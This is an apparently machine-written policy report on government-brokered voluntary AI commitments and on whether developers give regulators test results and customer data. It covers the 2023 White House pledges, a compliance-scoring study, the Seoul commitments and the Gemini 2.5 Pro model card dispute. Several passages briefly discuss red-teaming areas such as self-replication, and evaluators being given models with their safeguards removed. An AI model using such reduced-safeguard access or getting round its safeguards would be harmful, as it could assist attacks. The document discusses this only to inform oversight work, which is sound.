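# Voluntary AI commitments brokered by governments, and whether companies give regulators their test results and customer data

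## What governments ask AI companies to hand over

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise by a company about how it will build, test or release its models. The company negotiates the promise with a government or makes it at a government's invitation, and no law requires it. Since 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have brokered several such promises with frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. Many of these promises concern information. A developer knows how its model performed in testing and can often see what its customers do with it, while a government that wants to judge the model's dangers or economic effects mostly has to ask the developer for that information.

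According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves). They never share much of this outside the company, sometimes for reasons the report describes as legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping the model secure.

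A company may have no customer data to hand over for a model if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers often cannot monitor how people use such models, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can log its use.

### Four arrangements, from a promise to an order

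The loosest arrangement is a public pledge. Executives sign a text, and the penalty for ignoring it is mostly embarrassment. Seven companies did this at the White House in July 2023, and *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) described the result as "voluntary and unenforceable". Governments have continued to broker such pledges. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported a new White House text with six signatories in September 2026, and *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported a set of ten British-brokered principles that December.

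A signed testing agreement is narrower and more definite, because one company and one government body settle what the testers will receive and on what terms. In the United States, that body has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Participation remained voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

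The European Union's AI Act places four extra duties on the developers of the most capable models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that legislators worded these duties broadly and left the detail to a code of practice that companies may choose to sign. A developer that declines must still obey the Act and find some other way to show that it does.

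Companies must obey a legal order, whether it is a statute, a regulation or a court's command. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The order lasted less than fifteen months, which shows that a binding duty can end sooner than a pledge. American states have since passed their own laws. Under California's S.B. 53, according to CSIS, a developer typically has 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

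### Test results and access to models

A published summary of test findings is the easiest thing for a company to hand over. The company risks little beyond bad publicity and giving competitors some hints, and officials learn only what it chose to print. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a summary can mislead if the developer reports only the results it got with safeguards on (the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests). The model then looks less dangerous than it will be once users find a way round those safeguards.

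Confidential reports vary widely in how much they disclose. The least detailed is an attestation, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR, an outside evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller report gives the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals behind each figure. The fullest includes transcripts of red-teaming, testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harm or misbehave. Officials can use the transcripts to judge whether a model scored low on a weapons test because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor. But Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts may also contain details of specific pathogens or of holes in the safeguards, so a leak could itself cause harm. Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a file showing that the company knew of a danger before release would be useful to anyone who later sued.

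Companies tend to make loosely worded promises to share such reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on sharing information with governments and industry peers, because the developer said only that it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" tell them if a model posed an unmitigated risk to public safety.

Officials with access to the finished model can ask it their own questions. Access before the public can use the model is called pre-release access. Testers usually work "black-box", typing in prompts and reading the outputs without seeing inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. If a finished model declines to help with a virus, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer.

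Testing time can also be short. The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The developer may keep changing the model after the testers finish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how a developer could guarantee that the model it deploys is the one the evaluators saw. Giving testers access takes up the company's staff time, and it may delay the launch or let word of an unreleased product get out.

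To keep refusals from interfering with tests, a developer can reduce a model's safeguards by supplying a version without the training that teaches it to decline harmful requests, or by switching off the filters that screen prompts and answers. CAISI frequently receives such models, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. They give testers a much better estimate of the worst that a determined user could do. But they are also more dangerous than the models the company sells, and a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack.

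Some evaluators also want to retrain the model on their own data or read its internal signals as it works. This gives the most accurate results, but it also puts the company's most valuable secrets at risk, because a skilled evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model's design or even its weights. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site sessions and non-disclosure agreements can contain most of these risks. But they are arguing for wider access, and they concede that some of the privacy-protecting tools are not yet efficient enough for reliable use at scale.

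Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, intellectual-property and non-disclosure requirements (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). These requirements suggest what companies worry about. Because the access is timed to a release, this kind of arrangement can miss a model that the company uses only in-house, for instance to speed up its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes separate disclosures for such models, covering their capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

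Even generous access gives regulators limited knowledge. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to make results informative outside the test's specific settings.

### Customer data

Aggregated usage data are statistics on how many people use a model and for what, without identifying individuals. They are more useful to economists than to safety officials. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* mentions supplying them for economic and labour-market analysis. An official could learn which occupations have taken up AI and how fast. The company gives away some commercial intelligence, and it may still identify people if it breaks the figures down too finely (by small town and rare profession, for example).

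Officials can learn from customers' identities who is renting a powerful model, which matters if the renter is under sanctions or fronting for a foreign military. Banks have long had to identify their customers under "know-your-customer" rules. California's S.B. 1047 would have extended such duties to model developers and the operators of large computing clusters, according to CSIS, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Executive Order 14409 takes a voluntary approach. It invites developers to choose, together with the government, the trusted partners who will get early access, so the officials involved learn who those partners are. A customer list is a trade secret in most industries, and some customers would leave a supplier that shared it.

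User records are the account details and conversations of identifiable customers. They can show what a particular person asked and what the model answered, so they are more useful to police investigating a suspect than to a body that tests models. They are also the riskiest material for a company to hand over, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. A company that shared such records without good legal grounds could face privacy claims and lose many users.

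Sharing user records differs from sharing test results in principle as well as in risk. A company can choose to disclose its test results because they are largely its own, but user records concern people who were not party to the negotiation or to any agreement with the government. A company that shares test results freely may therefore have good reason to withhold user records, and its willingness to share one is poor evidence of its willingness to share the other.

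### Why governments ask and why companies agree

Governments can get pledges from companies faster than they can pass laws. The White House had its first set about eight months after the launch of ChatGPT, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to enactment. Pledges also don't need a vote in Congress, where members have introduced many AI bills but enacted little, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that, without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies keep their promises.

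Officials may also not know what to write into a law. The European legislators chose a flexible code because the technology was new. Governments also fear slowing the industry down or driving it elsewhere. Trump's June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that he rejected hours before he was due to sign it.

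Companies sign partly for their reputation, since appearing at the White House helps a firm whose product frightens people. Government support can also make it safer for rivals to cooperate. Competitors who share safety findings may face antitrust problems, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the White House's 2023 endorsement might ease that concern.

Influence over later law probably matters more. CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them American state bills, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while those closest to existing industry practice had become law. Drafts of New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 both required the use of outside evaluators, but lawmakers removed the requirement amid industry opposition, although Illinois kept it. CSIS prefers the explanation that the same firms, academics and campaigners took part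 in all the negotiations at once, though the pattern also looks like companies writing their own rules.

Companies also submit their own proposals. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework* in June 2026, the same week as Trump's order, a bipartisan draft bill and meetings between the company's chief executive and congressional leaders.

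Companies also make voluntary commitments to avoid stricter requirements. According to Tom's Hardware, the testing agreements of May 2026 came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one, since companies do not negotiate such agreements overnight. A pledge may also reduce the pressure on legislators to act, and Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 commitments would lead to regulation or block it.

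### The free-rider problem

When a pledge costs money to keep, each signatory has an incentive to leave that to the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, both promise to give the government a month of pre-release access and to fix whatever the testers find. Keeping the promise costs a developer 3 units. Each developer that keeps it makes a disaster less likely and raises public trust in AI generally, which is worth 2 units to A and 2 to B.

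| | B keeps the pledge | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A skips it | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by skipping the pledge whether B keeps it (2 against 1) or skips it (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both skip it and get 0, although each would get 1 if both kept it.

Suppose the government announces that it will seek a law if either company breaks its commitment. The law would reduce each company's payoff by 4, and both companies think it has a one-half chance of passing. The threat therefore reduces each company's expected payoff by 2 in every outcome except the one where both keep their commitments.

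| | B keeps the pledge | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −3, B gets 0 |
| A skips it | A gets 0, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

A company that expects the other to comply now does better by complying too (1 against 0). The threat works only if the chance of the law passing exceeds one in four. At one in ten, a company still does better by skipping (1.6 against 1). Even when the threat is credible, A will skip if it expects B to skip (−2 against −3), because the law is likely to come anyway. So each company needs some assurance that the other will comply.

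A penalty works better if it falls only on the company that skips. If the expected penalty is still 2, a company that complies while the other skips gets −1, but would get −2 if it skipped too, so complying is the better choice whatever the other company does.

Congress's record makes the threat of a federal law fairly weak, but a president has other ways to pressure companies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first eight weeks under Trump's order as a period of government pressure in which the labs were "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". During those weeks, Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for nineteen days under an export-control order. De Mooy is inferring the companies' motives, and the shutdown may not have been a punishment for refusing tests. Even so, a rival would still have had reason to think refusal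 was riskier than before.

### Five questions for every case

The payoffs above assume that the government can tell who has skipped. Whether it can depends on details that vary considerably between arrangements. Five questions help identify these details.

1. What did the company promise? The verbs matter. The 2023 White House text, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces it, has companies "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which a few meetings might satisfy.
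2. What did it hand over? A company can praise its own openness on the strength of a published summary while testers wait for a version of the model with the safeguards off.
3. To whom? A technical institute, an intelligence agency, a police force and a privacy regulator can do very different things with the same file. Under Executive Order 14409 the director of the National Security Agency decides which models fall within the scheme.
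4. Who could check? Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October 2026 that the administration had still not released its framework for that scheme, so outsiders could not know which models it covered, let alone whether a developer had complied.
5. What did refusal cost? The answer may be nothing, a bad week in the press, the loss of government business or a fine, and a company's signature means something different in each case.

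## The White House commitments of 2023 and who kept them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House about how they would build and release AI. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as a "bridge to government action" and says the administration was developing an executive order. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

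These companies all signed much the same text, though their businesses are quite different. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Palantir sells software to governments and firms.

### The eight commitments

The July version appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In outline, each company promised to:

1. red-team its models, using both its own staff and outsiders;
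2. "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models;
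7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies did not offer governments any customer data in any of the eight commitments. The text mentions users' identities only to protect them. A watermark must identify the service or model that made an image, but it "need not include any identifying user information".

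### Red-teaming and information sharing

Under the red-teaming clause, each company promises a testing programme that draws on independent experts and covers all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. The programme must give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination.

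The clause commits the company to describing its red-teaming procedures in public reports, but not to giving any government the findings. The sixth commitment adds that those reports should include the results of adversarial testing and, as far as it is responsible to publish them, the company's safety evaluations. As written, the commitments give the public a stronger claim to the test results than any government has. An official who wanted unpublished material, such as the transcripts or a finding too dangerous to publish, would have to ask for it, and the company could decline without breaking its commitment.

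Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments also don't specify how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. Under them, senior managers can approve a launch without being briefed on the results, and a company can have outside experts test only an earlier version that may still change.

The information-sharing clause is looser. It firmly commits each company only to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, and companies will engage closely with governments "as appropriate". A company that joins a standards group has arguably done all the clause strictly requires. The clause names no agency to receive information, sets no deadline or format, and leaves open whether "information" includes the result of any particular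 test.

The administration's publicity made the companies' promises sound considerably firmer than they were in the text. The September announcement said that companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments".

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which sets out the September signatories' version, also adds that the forum may share information only "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The reference to contracts could matter a good deal to companies like Salesforce and Palantir, whose customers may have negotiated confidentiality terms.

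### Which models, and for how long

Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, in which case almost every leading model since then is covered. It could also mean at the time of each new model's release, in which case a developer would not have to red-team its models as long as they never surpassed the best ones already available.

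The September text avoids this problem by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. Cohere, for instance, would have to test any model that beat its own previous best, even if it was far behind OpenAI's. Both versions leave out models that are dangerous in one field but not more powerful overall, such as a specialised biology model.

This limit probably doesn't apply to the information-sharing clause, which mentions no particular models. But since the clause requires so little, its wider coverage doesn't help governments much.

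The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't specify who decides when that has happened, or whether a state or European law would count. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered some of the same ground, but the White House evidently thought the commitments were still in force, because it accepted Apple's signature nine months later. A company that wanted to leave today could argue that California's S.B. 53 or the EU's AI Act had ended its promise, although it could also leave without giving a reason because the commitments are voluntary.

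### The companies' own account after one year

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. Inflection, whose founder Mustafa Suleyman had left for Microsoft, declined to comment.

The magazine rated progress on red-teaming as "Good". All six companies said they used internal and external testers. Anthropic reported that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 before its launch, and that METR had made an "initial exploration" of how far the model could act on its own. Microsoft had worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sources, on the risk of abusive deepfakes. Meta had evaluated Llama 3 for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation.

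On information sharing, the verdict was "More work is needed". The companies mostly listed organisations they had joined. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for discussing AI safety, five days after the July 2023 announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All seven signatories belonged to a large consortium run by the US standards agency NIST. Several had worked with academics and nonprofits on benchmarks or guidance. None of this shows that the companies gave American officials any unpublished test results.

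The magazine also judged the companies against the White House announcement, which was worded more firmly than the text they signed, and this makes their record look worse. But its evidence came largely from the companies. Nonnecke, the Berkeley researcher, said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the replies, said it wasn't clear whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway.

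### Scoring the sixteen companies

In August 2025, Bommasani, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and Kevin Klyman published a fuller assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each item. A 1 means they found public documents showing the company had done what the item required.

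They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. They searched model reports, policies and blog posts by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to find documents they had missed. Two of the four independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and agreed on 363 (about 76%). All four then discussed the rest. They attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

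The companies scored 53% on average. The table gives each company's overall score, its scores on red-teaming and information sharing, and whether it received credit for the one item on sharing information with government.

| Company | Signed | Overall | Red-teaming | Information sharing | Shares with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
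| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% | 75% | No |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% | 75% | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% | 75% | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% | 75% | No |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0% | 50% | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 67% | 25% | No |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 0% | 50% | No |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | 0% | 25% | No |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 33% | 25% | No |
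| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | 33% | 50% | No |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 0% | 25% | No |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% | 25% | No |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 33% | 50% | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% | 25% | No |

(At one point the paper gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each. The scores above come from its item-by-item results, which match the averages it reports.)

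The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang's team suspect that the commitments already suited the July companies' businesses better, so the difference is weak evidence that signing changed anyone's behaviour. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership alone earned a company two of the 30 items, worth almost 7 percentage points.

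Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

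Default scores inflate the watermarking figure. Half the companies received full marks because they didn't make audio or image models, while the other half averaged about 84%. The low figure for weight security also includes a default score, since Palantir received full marks because it doesn't develop frontier models. Counting Palantir's score as zero lowers the average to 17%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

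Red-teaming, which MIT Technology Review had rated "Good", averages only 35% here. Much of the difference comes from the ten companies that the magazine didn't assess or that didn't reply to it. The six that did reply average 67%. Wang's team also set a stricter test, giving credit for coverage only to companies that had published evidence of red-teaming in all five areas the text lists. OpenAI and Anthropic met this test. Google fell short because its report on the Gemini models didn't cover the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, and Microsoft because its testing framework left out self-replication.

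Only five of the sixteen companies published evaluations for severe dangers such as biological weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Anthropic and OpenAI did both. Amazon, Google and Meta described how they carried out adversarial tests but didn't give the results. This is a clearer failure than most others in the study, because the sixth commitment calls for publishing these results.

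The scores have other weaknesses. A binary mark can't distinguish a thorough programme from one that barely passes. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The team judged each company mainly on one flagship model, so Microsoft's score depends on its own Phi-4 and not on the OpenAI models it sells. Some of the evidence is also imprecise. For example, the reference for Google's statement of Gemini's intended uses is a document about Gemma, a separate family of Google models.

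### How Amazon scored 75% without sharing with government

The information-sharing commitment has four items, each worth 25 percentage points. Amazon's scores show how little the total depends on government.

| Item | Amazon's score | Evidence | Companies earning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public safety information with other companies | 1 | Frontier Model Forum membership | 9 of 16 |
| Shares non-public safety information with government | 0 | None found | 2 of 16 |
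| Belongs to a forum for safety standards | 1 | NIST consortium membership | 16 of 16 |
| That forum, or another, shares sensitive information on risks | 1 | Frontier Model Forum membership | 7 of 16 |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each scored 75%, earning three of the four items by joining two organisations. Across the four items, the sixteen companies earned 34 of a possible 64 marks, an average of 53%. Their average on the government item alone was 12.5%.

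The scoring favours sharing within the industry. A company that gave the government every test result in confidence, and told its competitors nothing, would score 50% if it also belonged to the NIST consortium, 25 points below Amazon. Wang's team were following the text, which mentions companies and governments in the same sentence and is mostly about the forum. But only the government item, not the 53%, measures whether regulators receive test results.

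### What a zero means

To earn credit for the government item, a company needed a lasting arrangement, set up on its own initiative, for giving officials safety information that the public didn't have. Selling AI to a government agency, testifying to Congress and answering an investigation didn't count. Neither did the NIST consortium, because the team found no evidence that companies used it to pass on confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit through their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

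The other companies fell short for different reasons. Google mentioned conferences and meetings but did not make clear whether it had shared anything confidential. Microsoft and Meta had government customers but published nothing about what those customers learned about their models. Meta also claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but the team credited that under public reporting instead. Inflection had answered questions from the British government before its 2023 AI safety summit, but the team found no sign that the answers went beyond public information.

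A zero therefore means that the company hadn't published evidence of a regular, confidential channel, not that officials received nothing. The companies never promised to publicise what they told governments, and Wang's team accept that some may not be allowed to, since governments can insist on secrecy too.

Still, the zeros probably reflect a real absence in at least two cases. A company has good reason to announce that it's cooperating with government safety testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024. Google and Microsoft didn't reach similar agreements with the same American body until May 2026, so they are unlikely to have had an equivalent arrangement at the end of 2024 and kept it quiet. The two positive marks show that a channel existed, but not how much the institute learned through it.

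Wang's team recommends that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a report six months after signing. The team singles out Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to the steps it has taken. A company could use such a report to show that it had given officials its test results, without making the results public.

### The period of compulsory reporting

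Some test results reached the American government in this period because companies had to share them. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing potential "dual-use" (civilian and military) AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review, this included records of how companies trained and developed the systems, along with the results of red-team safety tests.

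The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. By late January 2024, the government had used the Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The order filled gaps in the voluntary text by naming the Commerce Department as the recipient and specifying that the information included test results. It also replaced "work toward" with a legal duty.

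Nine months later, officials reported that companies had complied. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists three things that developers had reported to the Commerce Department: the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they owned that could do the training. Reporting training plans goes beyond anything in the 2023 commitments, which deal mostly with existing models, and gives officials time to prepare for a new model.

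The evidence for these filings is thin, however. The US Department of Commerce described them in almost the same words, but its statement isn't independent confirmation, because the department was part of the same administration and was marking the same anniversary. Neither statement names the companies that filed. Companies had "notified" the department "about the results", which could mean they sent anything from full test records to a paragraph reporting no problems.

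Even so, the filings are another reason not to treat the zeros in the 2025 study as proof that officials received nothing. If Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon filed a report, it gave the government red-team results and still scored zero. Wang's team would probably have given the same score even if they had known about the report, because they were looking for companies that had acted on their own initiative.

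Gizmodo's *The Biden Administration Touts Its Big Year in AI* described a proposed regulation under which developers would send the Commerce Department their safety test results every quarter. The voluntary commitments had no such regular schedule. The regulation was still a proposal at the end of October 2024, less than three months before President Biden left office.

By January 2024 the administration had also drafted a rule for cloud companies, which rent out the computing power developers use to train models. According to BABL AI's *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order*, the rule would have required American cloud companies to report when foreign clients trained advanced models that could enable harm. To comply, a provider would have had to find out who its customers were, which were foreign, and which were training large models.

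This would have given officials the identities of foreign clients training powerful models, but not what ordinary people typed into a chatbot. Much of the work would have fallen on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud businesses and had all signed the July 2023 commitments. The administration had negotiated a loose promise about safety information, but it proposed a legal requirement to get customers' names.

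Wang's team point out that nobody rescinded the voluntary commitments when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer that had been reporting its red-team results under the order was left with its earlier promise to "work toward" sharing information.

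## The Seoul commitments and pre-release testing in the United Kingdom

Ten months after the first White House pledges, the British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a wider group of companies and announced them on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

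The full text of the Seoul commitments appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. One paragraph repeats the eight White House commitments, including the loose promise to "work toward information sharing". The main addition is each company's promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies promised nothing about customer data.

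### What a safety framework must contain

A framework has to answer three questions:

1. At what point would a risk be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it? The company should explain how it chose these thresholds and give specific examples.
2. How will the company keep risks below the thresholds, both by changing how the model behaves and by protecting its weights?
3. What will the company do if a model reaches a threshold anyway? In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or release the model at all.

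Companies should set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate".

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai.

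A framework is a policy statement, so officials can learn from it which test result would make a company stop, but not which result the company's latest model got.

### Trusted actors and home governments

In Paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They "should still share more detailed information" that they withhold from the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body", again "as appropriate". This "should" is probably weaker than the "will" used in the main promises.

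A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The British government brokered the text, but it is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories, because none has its headquarters in Britain. Its testers can receive information under paragraph VII if the company regards them as trusted actors, or perhaps if the US government appoints them.

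If Anthropic found that a new model gave real help with making a pathogen, and judged the details too dangerous to publish, Paragraph VII would call on the company to share them with the US government. Anthropic could keep that commitment without telling British officials anything.

### What developers promise to tell governments

Paragraph VII is so loose that a firmer promise would have to come from the companies themselves. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what the leading developers had said about notifying governments of a dangerous model.

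| Developer | Promise to notify a government, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's second-level safety standard |
| Google DeepMind | will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| OpenAI | None found |
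| Meta | None found |
| xAI | None found |

Anthropic's promise is the firmest, because it specifies a country and what triggers a notice. But the agency that receives the notice learns only that a model has passed a threshold, and would have to ask for the test results behind that judgement. Google's promise leaves more to the company, which decides whether the risk is material, whether it has dealt with the risk, and whether telling officials would make frontier AI safer.

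Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute found only two that had promised to share such information with a government.

Some developers publish statistics and case studies about their customers' activity. OpenAI reports how many accounts it has banned in particular operations and names the hostile groups behind them. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned and the number of requests it has received from law enforcement. These publications don't give officials the records of identifiable customers.

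Companies have since shared more with governments than these promises suggest. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving British testers recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). OpenAI was letting a foreign government test its models even though the institute had found no promise from the company to notify any government. California's S.B. 53 has also made some notification compulsory by requiring reports of safety incidents, though a worrying test result may not count as one.

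### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model and its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in *Fortune*, that critics saw this as a breach of the White House and Seoul commitments and of a G7 code of conduct that Google had accepted in 2023. The dates below come from that article, a later one by Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, and an account in TIME.

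| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model, labelled "experimental", and opens it to all free users within days |
| 2 April | Google tells *Fortune* that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a first model card, 22 days after release, with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Google replaces it with a 17-page version that gives specific evaluations and mentions unnamed "third-party external testers" |
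| Late June | Google appears to publish a longer report |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish their letter; Google confirms that British government testers have had the model |

The government testers work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Google told TIME that it gave them the model only after releasing it on 25 March. TIME didn't report the exact day Google shared it with them.

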